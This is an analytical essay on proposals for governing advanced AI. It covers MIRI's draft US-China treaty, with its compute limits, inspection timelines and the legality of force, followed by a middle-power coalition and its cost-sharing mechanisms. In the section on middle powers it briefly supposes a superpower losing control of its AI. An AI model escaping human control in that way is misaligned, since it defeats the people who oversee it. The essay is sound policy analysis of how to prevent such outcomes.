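In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that studies the dangers of very capable AI, published a draft treaty under which the United States and China would police large AI projects together. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the treaty's fifteen articles and explains the reasons for each.

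The draft agreement is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, until researchers know how to do it safely. That might take decades. Its authors expect catastrophe if developers build it with today's methods, and argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt. Someone who thinks the risk is far smaller will find much of the draft too severe, especially the parts on the use of force. The authors concede that governments are not yet ready to sign such a treaty, and they call their numerical limits guesses.

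### The limits on training and chips

| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Any training below those limits | Above 10^22 FLOP | Allowed with advance approval and monitoring |
| Owning a cluster of AI chips | Above 16 H100-equivalents | Allowed only at declared, monitored sites |

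An H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one Nvidia H100. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 well-run H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

The ban on new training starts at 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. DeepSeek used about three times that much to train its V3 model. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. People could keep using those models, many of which have public weights, but could not train them much further.

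The draft sets a low limit because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Better algorithms also reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, two years from now a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what takes about 9 × 10^24 today. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training of general-purpose models, and requires each member to punish people who carry out banned research.

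Members would have 120 days to find every cluster above the chip limit and bring it into a declared site. Inspectors there would use cameras, power readings and the other verification tools described earlier. If inspectors still could not be sure enough what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

### Who would run the agreement

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could admit others later. The Council would set policy and the budget, approve short-notice inspections and appoint the head of a Coalition Technical Body. It could make these decisions only by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions.

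The technical body would track chips, collect information about possible violations and keep a list of permitted training methods. Its head could change the FLOP and chip limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. This would let the body respond to a sudden improvement in algorithms without waiting for a negotiation.

A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to show the technical body its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then both have to approve the run in writing. An American inspector could therefore hold up a Chinese company's permitted research, or a Chinese inspector an American company's, and the draft does not require inspectors to give reasons for refusing.

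Each member would promise to prevent forbidden training by any company or person within its jurisdiction. The general rules on state responsibility leave explicit duties of this kind to treaties. A member that discovered such training itself would have to report and stop it.

Developers have no formal part in the dispute procedure. Only member states can raise a concern or answer one, so an innocent developer would depend on its government to defend it, perhaps using records the government had never seen. The European Commission, by contrast, normally has to hear a developer before acting against it.

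### A suspected breach, step by step

Suppose an informant tells the American government that a company is training a model on 4,800 undeclared H100s in another member country. Under Article XI, the United States would notify that country, the Council and the head of the technical body. The accused country would have 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to explain. If its answer did not settle the matter, the United States could ask the Council for a challenge inspection under Article X. Once the Council called for one, the country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours.

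If the accused country used all the time available and the Council decided instantly, inspectors would arrive after six days, or 518,400 seconds. An H100 running at about 40% of its peak speed performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The number of chips that could complete a forbidden run in that time is

10^24 ÷ (518,400 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 4,800

The company's progress would look like this if it began training at the moment the United States raised its concern:

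| Step | Latest time | Share of 10^24 FLOP completed |
|---|---|---|
| The United States raises a concern | Start | 0% |
| The accused country acknowledges it | 36 hours | 25% |
| The accused country explains | 5 days | 83% |
| The Council calls for an inspection | No deadline, here assumed immediate | 83% |
| Inspectors enter the site | 24 hours after the call | Almost 100% |

A real company would probably have started before anyone noticed, and would finish sooner. It might also use its chips more efficiently. Elsewhere in the draft, Scher and colleagues assume a speed that relies on lower-precision arithmetic. At that speed, about 1,950 H100s could finish in six days.

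The accused country can respond before its time runs out, and the United States does not have to wait for its explanation, because Article X lets a member ask for an inspection directly. If the Council agreed at once, inspectors could arrive within a day, and a company would need about 29,000 H100s to complete the whole run before they arrived. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres as small as 10,000 H100-equivalents, but are unsure about clusters of 1,000. The direct route would therefore work reasonably well against sites large enough to finish the run in a day, since those are also the easiest to find.

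The lack of a deadline for the Council matters more than the five days allowed for an explanation. A Council member that wanted to protect a company could keep asking for more evidence. Even an honest Council might take several days to examine satellite images or question an informant.

A completed run of 10^24 FLOP would not necessarily be a disaster, because models trained with several times as much computation already exist. With 4,800 chips, the company would need two months to reach 10^25 FLOP. The low limit gives the Council some room for delay, though it would have less if algorithms kept improving.

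Stopping the chips during the inquiry would prevent the company from taking advantage of the delay. The technical body can already pause an approved run that shows worrying results, but Article X contains no similar power over a suspected secret site. While inspectors wait to enter, officials can watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. They could find a copy of the model on a drive, but not one sent over the internet. A treaty could require a pause and, if the suspicion proved wrong, refund its cost, about $1.4 million at the rental price used earlier.

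### What the Council could do to a violator

If the Council found a violation, it could require more monitoring or new restrictions on the country's AI work, make the country give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which include sabotage and military force. Scher and colleagues present these as examples and do not require the Council to try them in order.

Taking a developer's chips would limit its next training run, but the developer would still have the model it had already trained. The Council could perhaps order the developer to delete that model as a restriction on AI activities, though the draft does not list deletion as a measure.

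Surrendering hardware could also hurt people who had nothing to do with the violation. If the developer had rented its chips, the cloud provider would lose them, and the provider's other customers would lose access to them. The draft leaves open whether anyone would compensate the provider or its customers.

### Protective Actions

Article XII lets any member take Protective Actions when it has credible evidence that a state or "other actor" is breaking, or is about to break, the main limits in order to develop or deploy superintelligence. The other actor could be a company, even one operating in a country that has not joined the agreement. Protective Actions include cyberattacks on an AI project, chip seizures, and military strikes on hardware or buildings.

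The acting country must observe several limits:

- It must use force as a last resort, after measures such as sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council.
- The action must be necessary and proportionate, and the country must reduce harm to civilians where practical.
- It must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, either at the start or as soon as security allows.
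- It may not use the action to change a government, take resources or annex territory.
- It must stop once the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has ended, once the target has verifiably surrendered or destroyed the relevant equipment, or once the acting country itself decides that the threat is over.

The Council reviews the action afterwards and can penalise a country that acted improperly. In return for these limits, members promise not to treat a measured Protective Action as a provocation or retaliate against it.

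The requirement to try other measures first has an exception for "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". A forbidden training run could finish within a week on a few thousand chips, so a government could describe almost any such run as time-sensitive. Because sanctions take months to work, the exception could apply in most of the cases the rule is meant to cover.

The later review is also weaker than it looks, because the Council acts by consensus. The United States and China could jointly condemn a strike by a third country, but either could block a finding against its own strike. Article XII also does not require a country to get the Council's approval before acting. Scher and colleagues hope the short deadlines will persuade governments to wait for a ruling, but accept that no treaty can stop a state from taking action it considers essential to its security.

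The evidence problem is worse for a company than for a state. Under Article II, members assume that any unauthorised work above the training limits is aimed at creating superintelligence. They would assume this even of a company that used 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model for designing medicines without first getting an exemption. Its accusers would need evidence of the training run, but not of the company's purpose. That is reasonable when the demand is to stop training, because purposes are easy to disguise, but it is a weak justification for bombing a building.

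### How either power could block an inspection

An inspection needs the consent of the whole Council, so either the United States or China could apparently block an inspection of a secret site on its own territory. It could also block a finding that it had broken the agreement. Smaller countries would have no such protection. The procedure would therefore be weakest against developers in the United States and China, where most leading developers are based.

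Scher and colleagues model their inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the convention has the opposite default. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote to stop it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the vote. An AI treaty could similarly let an inspection proceed unless the Council agreed to cancel it. But the Council would have only two members, one accusing the other, so it would have no neutral member to cancel an abusive request, though the draft's limit of 20 inspections a year in any one country would provide some protection.

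The Chemical Weapons Convention also lets an accused country keep inspectors out of a site for up to 108 hours after they reach the country, whereas the MIRI draft allows 24 hours from when the Council calls for an inspection. Hiding a computer's purpose would be easier than removing every trace of a nerve agent, which supports the shorter limit.

The draft agreement would offset the veto by having each power also check the other independently. The technical body would have to give both governments everything it learned, unfiltered. Each could use satellites and intercepted signals, and members would have to protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. Inspectors from both countries would already be working at declared sites, so a veto on challenge inspections would mainly protect undeclared ones, though a government cheating deliberately would probably choose such a site.

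The paper proposing the agreement also argues that a small Council can decide quickly, and that the United States and China would dominate any realistic agreement anyway. Both countries accepted the risk of foreign inspectors entering a site against their will when they joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. No member has ever requested one of these challenge inspections, so nobody knows whether either country would allow one at a secret military laboratory.

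If one power blocked an inspection, the other would have to drop the matter, impose penalties alone or take Protective Actions. The veto could make force more likely, because the inspection might have shown the suspicion to be wrong.

### Whether force against an AI project would be lawful

The UN Charter bans the use of force between states, with two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorise it, and Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". The United States and China can each veto an authorisation. Scher and colleagues rely on Article 51, arguing that superintelligence would threaten every country and could arrive so fast that self-defence might require acting first.

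Lawyers disagree about whether a state may ever strike before it is attacked. Those who think it may usually start with the case of the *Caroline*, a steamer that British forces destroyed on the American side of the Niagara River in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, replied that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". In 2004 a panel advising the UN secretary-general accepted the use of force against an imminent attack, but said a state facing a more distant danger should go to the Security Council.

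Governments have rejected at least one preventive strike on a dangerous technology. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in June 1981 and claimed self-defence. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid as a clear violation of the Charter. In 2005 the International Court of Justice said that Article 51 does not allow a state to use force merely to protect its perceived security interests.

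Article 51 would make it even harder to justify force against a forbidden training run as self-defense than force against a reactor. Iraq might have deliberately used a bomb against Israel, while an AI developer might cause a catastrophe without meaning to attack anyone. The low training limit weakens the legal argument further, because a run slightly above 10^24 FLOP would be smaller than many that developers completed without disaster, and a government would struggle to call it an imminent attack. The argument would grow stronger as a project approached superintelligence, but by then other states might have little time to act.

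A strike on a company's data centre raises a separate problem because the data centre is on a state's territory. After the September 2001 attacks, the United States and several other countries claimed a right to use force against armed groups in states that were unwilling or unable to stop them. Other governments reject this doctrine. Its supporters developed it for groups that carry out attacks, and it would require them to ask first whether the host state could shut the company down itself, which the police in most countries could do within hours.

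Members might argue that ratifying the treaty counts as consent to Protective Actions. A state can ordinarily permit foreign forces to act on its territory, but lawyers disagree about whether it can give that permission irrevocably, years in advance. The UN Charter also prevails over other treaties, and a treaty that permitted aggression would be void. In any case, the argument would not apply to a country that never joined the treaty or has left it.

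Cyprus shows how this kind of permission can go wrong. In the 1960 Treaty of Guarantee, Britain, Greece and Turkey each reserved the right to act to restore the island's constitutional order. Turkey relied on that right when it invaded in July 1974, after a coup backed by the Greek military government. Governments still dispute whether the treaty allowed force, and Turkish troops are still on the island. The MIRI draft bans permanent occupation and specifies which kinds of action it covers. That would settle some of those arguments, but not when a country must leave.

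Cyber sabotage might be easier to defend legally than a missile strike. A cyber operation that only interrupted a training run and damaged nothing might not count as force. A member could then try to justify it as a countermeasure against a host state that had broken its duty to prevent the run. It could not justify a missile strike this way, because countermeasures cannot involve force.

### If the evidence is wrong

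In August 1998, two weeks after al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies, US missiles destroyed the privately owned Al-Shifa pharmaceutical plant in Sudan on evidence that later looked weak. American officials said a soil sample from the site contained a chemical used to make nerve gas, and reported the strike to the Security Council as self-defence. Tests commissioned by the plant's owner found no trace of it. In 1999 the US government released his frozen bank accounts when he challenged the freeze in court, but it never paid for the factory, and American courts refused to review the decision to attack it.

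An investigator of AI chips could make a similar mistake. In the earlier example of imperfect checks on 1,000 clusters, a second independent alarm raised the chance of a real violation to about 77%. A government that attacked after two alarms would still hit a compliant site almost one time in four. The draft does not define "credible evidence", so its standard might allow such an attack. The Council could penalise the attacker afterwards, but the measures in Article XI do not include compensation for the company.

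If the site were in China or the United States, the attacker would be striking a country with nuclear weapons. That country would have promised not to retaliate against a "measured" action, but its leaders could easily deny that the action was measured. They might also suspect that their rival wanted to destroy a competitor's data centres. Each power would have its own intelligence, and the two could honestly disagree about what the site contained.

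In their commentary, Scher and colleagues reply that governments that understood the danger would use force whether or not a treaty mentioned it. They would rather state the limits openly, to deter violators and make abuse easier to recognise. MIRI's *Summary* adds that the agreement tries to avert war by giving states other ways to check on each other and settle disputes. Scher and colleagues cite the June 2025 strikes on Iran as a precedent for action, though the attackers could see much less of the nuclear programme once inspectors had to leave.

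Their reply is persuasive for leaders already convinced that a rival's project could kill everyone. Such leaders might well attack without a treaty, and the rules could make them pause or explain themselves. For leaders who are less sure, Article XII could make an attack more likely because it gives them a legal argument and a promise of no reprisals. A treaty could reduce that risk by requiring the technical body to confirm the evidence before anyone used force. It might allow an exception when inspectors had already found a run under way and the host government refused to stop it.

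### Making restraint worthwhile

Penalties would matter less if both countries already preferred restraint. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, published on the website Just Security, Craig Martin and Michael Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each country. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026), the second part of their proposal, adds that governments can limit the development and release of frontier models in ways that outsiders can verify and independently audit.

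MIRI's authors also want extensive verification, but they consider the threat of force central to making their agreement work. Whether a treaty needs that threat depends partly on what a country would gain by cheating. Suppose, with invented numbers, that mutual restraint is worth 4 to each country, racing while the other holds back is worth 3, a race between both is worth 2, and holding back alone is worth nothing. If p is the chance that the other country holds back, restraint is the better choice when

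4p > 3p + 2(1 − p)

This is true when p is above two-thirds. Neither country then needs a threat, but each needs good evidence that the other is complying. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, similarly argues that a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes.

If racing while the other held back were worth 5, each country would prefer to race whatever it expected the other to do. Verification alone would not help, because each would cheat even if certain that the other was complying. An expected penalty of 2 would bring the value of cheating back to 3 and make restraint possible again. People who expect superintelligence to kill everyone place a very low value on winning the race, while those who expect it to bring lasting military dominance place a very high value on it. Much of the disagreement over enforcement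 therefore comes from disagreement about what the winner would get.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, says no one could verify China's compliance. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said in remarks quoted in the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). He also said China had "already rejected" slowing down. Verification researchers mostly agree that the tools are not ready, but some think they could be after a few years of work. The same week, Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a defence conference in Beijing that the two countries had a growing need to cooperate on AI.

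China would also have to accept the terms for stopping the race. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not agree to a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. The MIRI draft would partly solve this problem by applying the same training limits to both countries. But existing models would stay in use, so whichever country had the better models when the agreement began would keep that advantage.

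### From the 2026 talks to a treaty

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to adopt the whole draft at once. They describe one possible path that begins with a joint declaration by the two presidents, including a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals and elections. The countries would then set up secure communication channels and tell each other in advance about large training runs. They would adopt binding limits only after testing the verification methods together.

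The incident channel the two governments announced in September 2026 resembles part of the second stage. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) compares the agreed talks, which include no means of verification or enforcement, to the voluntary measures the United States and the Soviet Union used to try to prevent accidental escalation during the Cold War. Such a channel could help in the first days of a dispute under Article XI, when one government asks another to explain suspicious activity, provided that officials answer.

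Other countries would have little control over a finished agreement. The Council could amend the treaty as soon as its own members agreed, while everyone else could only make recommendations. A country such as France or India that joined and later objected to a change could leave after 12 months' notice. During that year it would have to hand over or disable all its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After leaving, it could still face Protective Actions if the remaining members had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence.

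## A coalition of middle powers and how its members share cost and risk

Countries other than the United States and China would have little say under the MIRI draft. Under a different proposal, middle powers would form a coalition without waiting for either superpower to join. Middle powers are states with sizeable economies or populations that cannot match the two superpowers in AI. The coalition's members would agree to deter anyone, including the superpowers, from building superintelligence.

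*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, an earlier paper by the researchers who designed this agreement, argues that middle powers will lose diplomatic leverage as companies in the superpowers automate large parts of the economy. A middle power can neither win an AI race nor stop one alone. Its remaining option is to side with a superpower and hope that the superpower respects its independence after gaining a decisive advantage, a strategy the researchers call the "Vassal's Wager". The wager also fails if the superpower loses control of its AI.

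The coalition would pressure other states to accept rules on chips, training and inspections like those in the MIRI draft, rather than replace those rules.

### Who would have to join

The agreement would take effect once its signatories accounted for at least 20% of both world GDP and world population. Until then, a government could sign without restricting any trade or angering a superpower. It would never have to impose sanctions with only two or three small partners.

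The two conditions are not equally hard to meet, as rounded figures for 2024 show:

| Possible members | Share of world GDP | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 18% | 6% |
| European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia | 30% | 9% |
| European Union and India | 21% | 23% |

The group of rich economies in the second row has less than half the people it needs. To reach 20% without India, it would have to add about 870 million people, roughly the combined population of Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico and Nigeria. India could therefore ask for large concessions in return for joining, such as a smaller share of the costs or a guaranteed supply of chips.

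An article in the Taipei Times (2026) argues that united middle powers could rival the influence of the United States and China because each has a different strength, such as Europe's markets, Canada's energy or Brazil's raw materials. Elbridge Colby, the US Defense Department's head of policy, thinks such countries have no coherent basis for alignment, according to GMF's *An Emerging Middle Powers Alignment?*. They do have a common interest on AI, since none of them controls the leading models. But the proposed coalition would be expensive, and it makes sense only to governments that are very afraid of superintelligence.

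GDP and population are also poor measures of a country's ability to slow an AI developer down. The Netherlands has about 1% of world GDP and 0.2% of the world's population, yet it is home to the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. A coalition that included the Netherlands and South Korea, with its memory-chip makers, would have far more power over AI than one of the same size without them. It would also depend on a few members whose companies stood to lose the most sales.

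### Red lines and penalties

Coalition members would control exports of AI hardware and software to all non-members and restrict imports of AI services from them. The proposal cites the Chemical Weapons Convention and the nuclear treaty as precedents. Since April 2000, for example, the chemical convention has forbidden its members to trade certain weapon ingredients with non-members, which gave chemical companies a reason to want their governments to join. Those rules cover only a short list of chemicals, though, while banks, hospitals and software firms worldwide use American AI services.

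Heavier penalties would depend on which of the agreement's red lines for AI research a state or company crossed. For those outside the verification system, penalties would rise with the danger of the line crossed, from stronger export controls to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, the coalition would treat the research as an imminent threat equal to an armed attack and let members claim self-defence. That claim faces the same legal objections as the MIRI draft's Protective Actions.

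Export controls and targeted sanctions can single out a company, but an embargo harms everyone in the company's home state. If that state never signed the agreement, it has not broken it by allowing the research, so members could probably not justify the embargo as a countermeasure. They would have to rely on the exception in world trade law for an "emergency in international relations", and the target state would surely dispute that an emergency existed.

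The heaviest penalties would hurt the coalition too. The United States bought about a fifth of the European Union's goods exports in 2024, and fully isolating it would stop that trade. The researchers hope the coalition never has to go that far. They expect each new member to make staying outside more damaging, until either superpower could badly weaken the other by joining and leaving it to face the rest of the world alone.

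This depends on starting early. One critic of the proposal objected that if American or Chinese leaders thought superintelligence was two to five years away, they would accept enormous economic losses for a chance at a decisive advantage. One of the researchers agreed, and said this was why the agreement also included the right of self-defence. The researcher thought economic measures could still slow the superpowers' programmes and give middle powers time to take military deterrence more seriously. A government that wants to avoid war therefore has reason to join soon or not at all.

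### Spreading retaliation over the members

Under the proposal, all members would impose each penalty together, an approach called "escalation in unison". Outsiders would know in advance the penalty for crossing each red line, and no member would have to act first and attract all the anger. According to the proposal, this would also distribute any retaliation among all members. But the target would still choose whom to punish, so members would have to compensate each other afterwards to share the harm.

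Suppose, with invented numbers, that a coalition has three members with 50%, 30% and 20% of its economy. Its sanctions cost the members 100 in lost trade, in proportion to their size, and the target's retaliation costs another 60. If the members pool everything, the smallest pays

0.20 × (100 + 60) = 32

Now suppose the target aims all its retaliation at the smallest member:

| Member | Cost without pooling | Transfer | Cost with pooling |
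|---|---|---|---|
| Largest (50%) | 50 | Pays 30 | 80 |
| Middle (30%) | 30 | Pays 18 | 48 |
| Smallest (20%) | 20 + 60 = 80 | Receives 48 | 32 |

Without the transfer, the smallest member pays as much as the largest would under pooling, although its economy is only two-fifths the size. With the transfer, it pays 32 whether the target aims at it alone or at every member, so the target gains nothing by singling it out.

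In late 2021, Lithuania was in the position of the smallest member. It let Taiwan open an office in Vilnius under the name "Taiwanese", and Chinese customs then began blocking Lithuanian goods. In the first ten months of 2022, Lithuania's exports to China were about 80% lower than a year earlier. The European Union brought a case at the World Trade Organization but later let it lapse. The European Commission also approved €130 million in aid to the affected companies, but Lithuania had to fund it.

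China denied that it had imposed any trade ban, which shows why it can be hard for a compensation fund to decide which losses count as retaliation. Customs officers can delay a cargo and cite health reasons, and a company whose sales were already falling can blame retaliation. If the fund pays every loss in full, exporters have little reason to look for other customers. Paying 80% or 90% would give them a reason, but the member facing retaliation would bear somewhat more of the loss.

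Members could also pay into a shared fund before any crisis. In the example, they would deposit 30, 18 and 12, and the fund would pay the whole 60 to whichever member suffered the retaliation. The final costs would be the same as in the table, but the smallest member would not have to trust two foreign parliaments to approve the money after the damage is done.

### Free-riding and the price of leaving

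If the coalition prevented a catastrophe, a country outside it would also be safer, without contributing anything. Economists call this free-riding. The temptation is strongest for small states, because their absence would hardly change the coalition's chances of success.

In the example, the smallest member saves 32 by leaving if the others pool their costs, and 80 if they do not and the target has singled it out. The benefits of membership plus any penalty for leaving must exceed that saving to keep it in. Compensation from the other members therefore reduces the penalty needed. If the target also offers the smallest member a trade deal worth 10 for leaving, its gain from leaving rises to 42 or 90.

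When a member leaves, those who stay are worse off. Suppose the target redirects its retaliation at the two remaining members. Their own sanctions cost them 80 and the retaliation costs them 60, for a total of 140. If they split this in proportion to size, the largest member pays 87.5 instead of 80, and the middle member pays 52.5 instead of 48. Both now have more reason to leave, and the sanctions they are paying for are weaker.

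A deposit that members forfeit if they leave would help hold the coalition together. Once the smallest member has deposited its 12, it would save only the remaining 20 by leaving. A larger deposit would make members less likely to leave but more hesitant to join, especially governments that expected the target to go after them first.

### Belgium's demand for a shared guarantee

The European Union tested these ideas in late 2025, when a plan to help Ukraine would have put most of the legal and financial risk on Belgium. Euroclear, a Brussels company that holds shares and bonds for banks and governments, had most of the Russian central-bank reserves that the Union froze after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Many of the bonds in those reserves had since matured into cash. The Commission wanted the Union to borrow this cash and lend it to Ukraine, which would repay the loan only if Russia paid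 reparations. Russia would keep its legal claim to the money, so if Euroclear had to return it before Ukraine repaid the loan, someone would have to cover the shortfall.

Belgium held about €185 billion of the Russian assets, according to IENE's *EU Leaders Will Loan 90 Billion Euros to Ukraine*. That is around 30% of Belgium's annual economic output. Belgium produces roughly 3.4% of the Union's output, so if all members had shared even a total loss in proportion to their output, Belgium would have borne about €6.3 billion.

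Prime Minister Bart De Wever called the plan "fundamentally wrong" in a letter to the Commission's president on 27 November, according to Kyiv Independent's *Belgian PM raises stakes on Kyiv lifeline* (2025). He did not rule it out, but demanded "legally binding, unconditional, irrevocable, on-demand, joint and several guarantees", Euronews (2025) reported. He wanted them to cover the €185 billion and any costs that might follow from using it, including interest and arbitration. President Putin had called the plan theft and threatened countermeasures.

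"Joint and several" means that Belgium could demand the full amount from any guarantor, which would then have to recover the others' shares from them. In the three-member example, suppose the largest member refuses to pay its 30. If each guarantor owes only its own share, the smallest member receives 18 and is left with a cost of 62. Under a joint and several guarantee, it can claim the whole 48 from the middle member, which then has to pursue the largest for 30. This protects the smallest member by shifting the risk of non-payment to the middle one. That risk helps explain why the weaker states wanted to know the limits of the guarantee before they agreed to it.

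The Commission's proposal included guarantees from member states, and possibly from other countries, for a loan of up to €210 billion. Verfassungsblog (2025) noted that foreign courts and arbitrators might still reject the Union's legal argument that states other than Ukraine could take countermeasures against Russia. The 2001 articles on state responsibility left that question open. An AI coalition that froze a superpower's assets over a forbidden training run would face the same legal doubt, and would also find it hard to show that the state had broken any obligation.

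### The joint borrowing of December 2025

On 3 December, the Commission had offered a second option, borrowing on the markets against the Union's own budget, according to Euromaidan Press' *EU approves €90bn joint debt for Ukraine as reparations loan hits wall*. National leaders chose it at the European Council summit on 18 December, after failing to agree on guarantees for Belgium. They promised Ukraine €90 billion for 2026 and 2027 (European Council, 2025). The Union secures the debt with its budget's "headroom", the difference between what it may demand from its members and what it plans to spend.

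If the Union pays 3% interest on the full sum, the loan costs €2.7 billion a year, and Belgium's share is a little under €100 million. Belgium accepted this modest and fairly certain cost to avoid a small chance of a ruinous one. Most other members also preferred the known cost.

The Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia did not want to share the debt, and the agreement left their financial obligations unchanged. The three produce less than 4% of the Union's output, so excusing them added little to what the other members had to pay. If Germany, which produces almost a quarter, had been excused too, the others would have had to pay about a third more. A coalition can win over a few small objectors by exempting them, but it cannot exempt everyone, and each exemption shows other members that they might get one too.

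Twenty-five of the leaders also supported a text asking for more work on the loan from Russian assets (European Council, 2025). In September 2026, Euronews' *Belgium pushes back against new attempt to use Russian assets* (2026) reported renewed Belgian resistance. One new idea was to move the money from Euroclear to a custodian under the Union's control, so that all 27 governments would share responsibility for it. Ukraine's finance ministry sent Brussels a proposal for this, according to European Pravda, a Ukrainian news site. In October, De Wever told his parliament that the Commission had promised not to propose any new operation with the assets at Euroclear, according to LB.ua.

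Euroclear doubts that a transfer would protect it. Edwin De Pauw, one of its managing directors, told the European Parliament on 19 November that he had seen no proposal that adequately explained how member states would absorb the risk. Hugo Dixon, who leads the campaign for a transfer, has drafted a regulation that would reimburse any "loss, cost, or expense". Kyiv Independent's *'No viable suggestions' on Russian assets yet, Belgium's Euroclear tells European Parliament* reported that when the newspaper asked him in September how the Union would pay, he said the Union would decide when the time came. Euroclear wants "enforceable and timely payment arrangements" first.

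Existing sanctions and Russia's responses to them cost Euroclear €233 million in the first nine months of 2026, including €162 million set aside for lawsuits in Russia, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Euroclear warnt vor Zugriff auf russische Milliarden*. A Moscow court ruled for Russia's central bank in May. De Pauw fears that Russia will try to enforce such judgments in countries outside the EU, whatever EU law says about who holds the money.

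On 18 November the Commission proposed to borrow another €45 billion for Ukraine, again using the EU budget as security. After nearly a year of discussion, member states had still not found a way to share the legal risk that satisfied Belgium and Euroclear.

The Netherlands could find itself in Belgium's position if a coalition told ASML to stop supplying a superpower. The Dutch government would want a guarantee before it ordered ASML to stop, and a year spent negotiating one would give a developer another year to train its model. Members would agree more easily on a guarantee in the founding treaty, before they knew who would need it, although the Dutch could already predict that they would be among the first to claim.

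### How the United Nations and the IAEA divide their budgets

Permanent organisations share their running costs by formula, which saves them from arguing over each case. The United Nations starts from each member's share of world income, averaged over several years, and gives discounts to countries with low incomes or large debts. No member pays more than 22% or less than 0.001% of the regular budget. For 2025 to 2027, the United States pays the maximum and China about 20%. The budget for 2026 is about $3.45 billion, so the smallest contribution is around $34,500.

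The IAEA sets members' contributions using the United Nations scale, adapted to its own membership. The United States pays about a quarter of the agency's regular budget, which is a little over €400 million a year. More than a third of that budget goes to safeguards inspections, for which the agency charges poorer members less than their ordinary share and richer members more. This adjustment matters politically as well as financially, because many poorer members have little nuclear material and would otherwise pay their full share of inspecting other countries' reactors.

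A similar scale would suit an AI inspectorate, since most countries have few AI chips. If the inspectorate cost €300 million a year and its members had a combined GDP of €30 trillion, each would pay 0.001% of its GDP. Estonia, with a GDP of about €40 billion, would pay about €400,000. If 30 members split the bill equally, it would pay €10 million, or about 25 times as much.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country that declares chemical weapons normally pays for their destruction and for the inspectors who watch it. Syria could not afford this in 2013, so other governments paid most of the bill. An AI body could likewise charge developers and data centres for monitoring, but if it depended on those fees, it might become reluctant to close down those that paid the most.

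A formula for sharing costs does not ensure that members pay on time. The United States owed the United Nations regular budget around $2 billion at the start of 2026, and the organisation was cutting staff and spending. A member that falls two years behind can lose its vote in the General Assembly, but that does not make up the missing money. A middle-power coalition would have no contributor as large as the United States, but losing India or the European Union would leave a similar shortfall.

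### Monitoring costs for small states

An AI coalition would have to watch outsiders as well as its own members. MIRI points out that every country outside an agreement adds to the cost of monitoring, and that this cost is highest at the beginning, when there are many outsiders and few members to share the work. If 30 of 190 countries join, each member has more than five outsiders to watch, compared with fewer than one if 100 join. The difference is smaller in practice because most outsiders own too few chips to matter.

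MIRI expects small countries to hesitate most because the expense is large compared with their economies and they have less intelligence equipment. It proposes that the richer founding members do the expensive early work and give poorer members technical help and access to the coalition's computing clusters for useful applications.

The richest founders in MIRI's plan are the United States and China. The middle-power coalition would begin without either country, and so without their satellites and intercepted signals, though members such as France, India and Japan have their own satellites. Small members would depend on these partners for evidence as well as money. A government in Lithuania or Uruguay would need some way to check intelligence from larger members before it accepted the costs of an embargo. A joint analysis centre with staff from small states could provide that, and would probably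 cost far less than a separate capability for each state.

### Pressure on one member at a time

Critics of the proposal also say that the United States could deal with coalition members separately, which would make early defection attractive even if the members had promised to share the costs. One of the proposal's designers called this a good point and said there had not been time to address it in the first version. The designer suggested very heavy penalties for defecting, but thought the coalition would hold only if its leaders sincerely feared superintelligence, because a government that expected to lose its independence even in the best outcome would be hard to bribe.

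This answer is stronger for current leaders than for their successors. An election could replace a frightened government with one that wanted a trade deal, and then only the exit penalty would keep the country in the treaty. The other members would also have to collect that penalty from a country the superpower supported. Keeping a deposit the country had already paid would be easier than collecting a fine.

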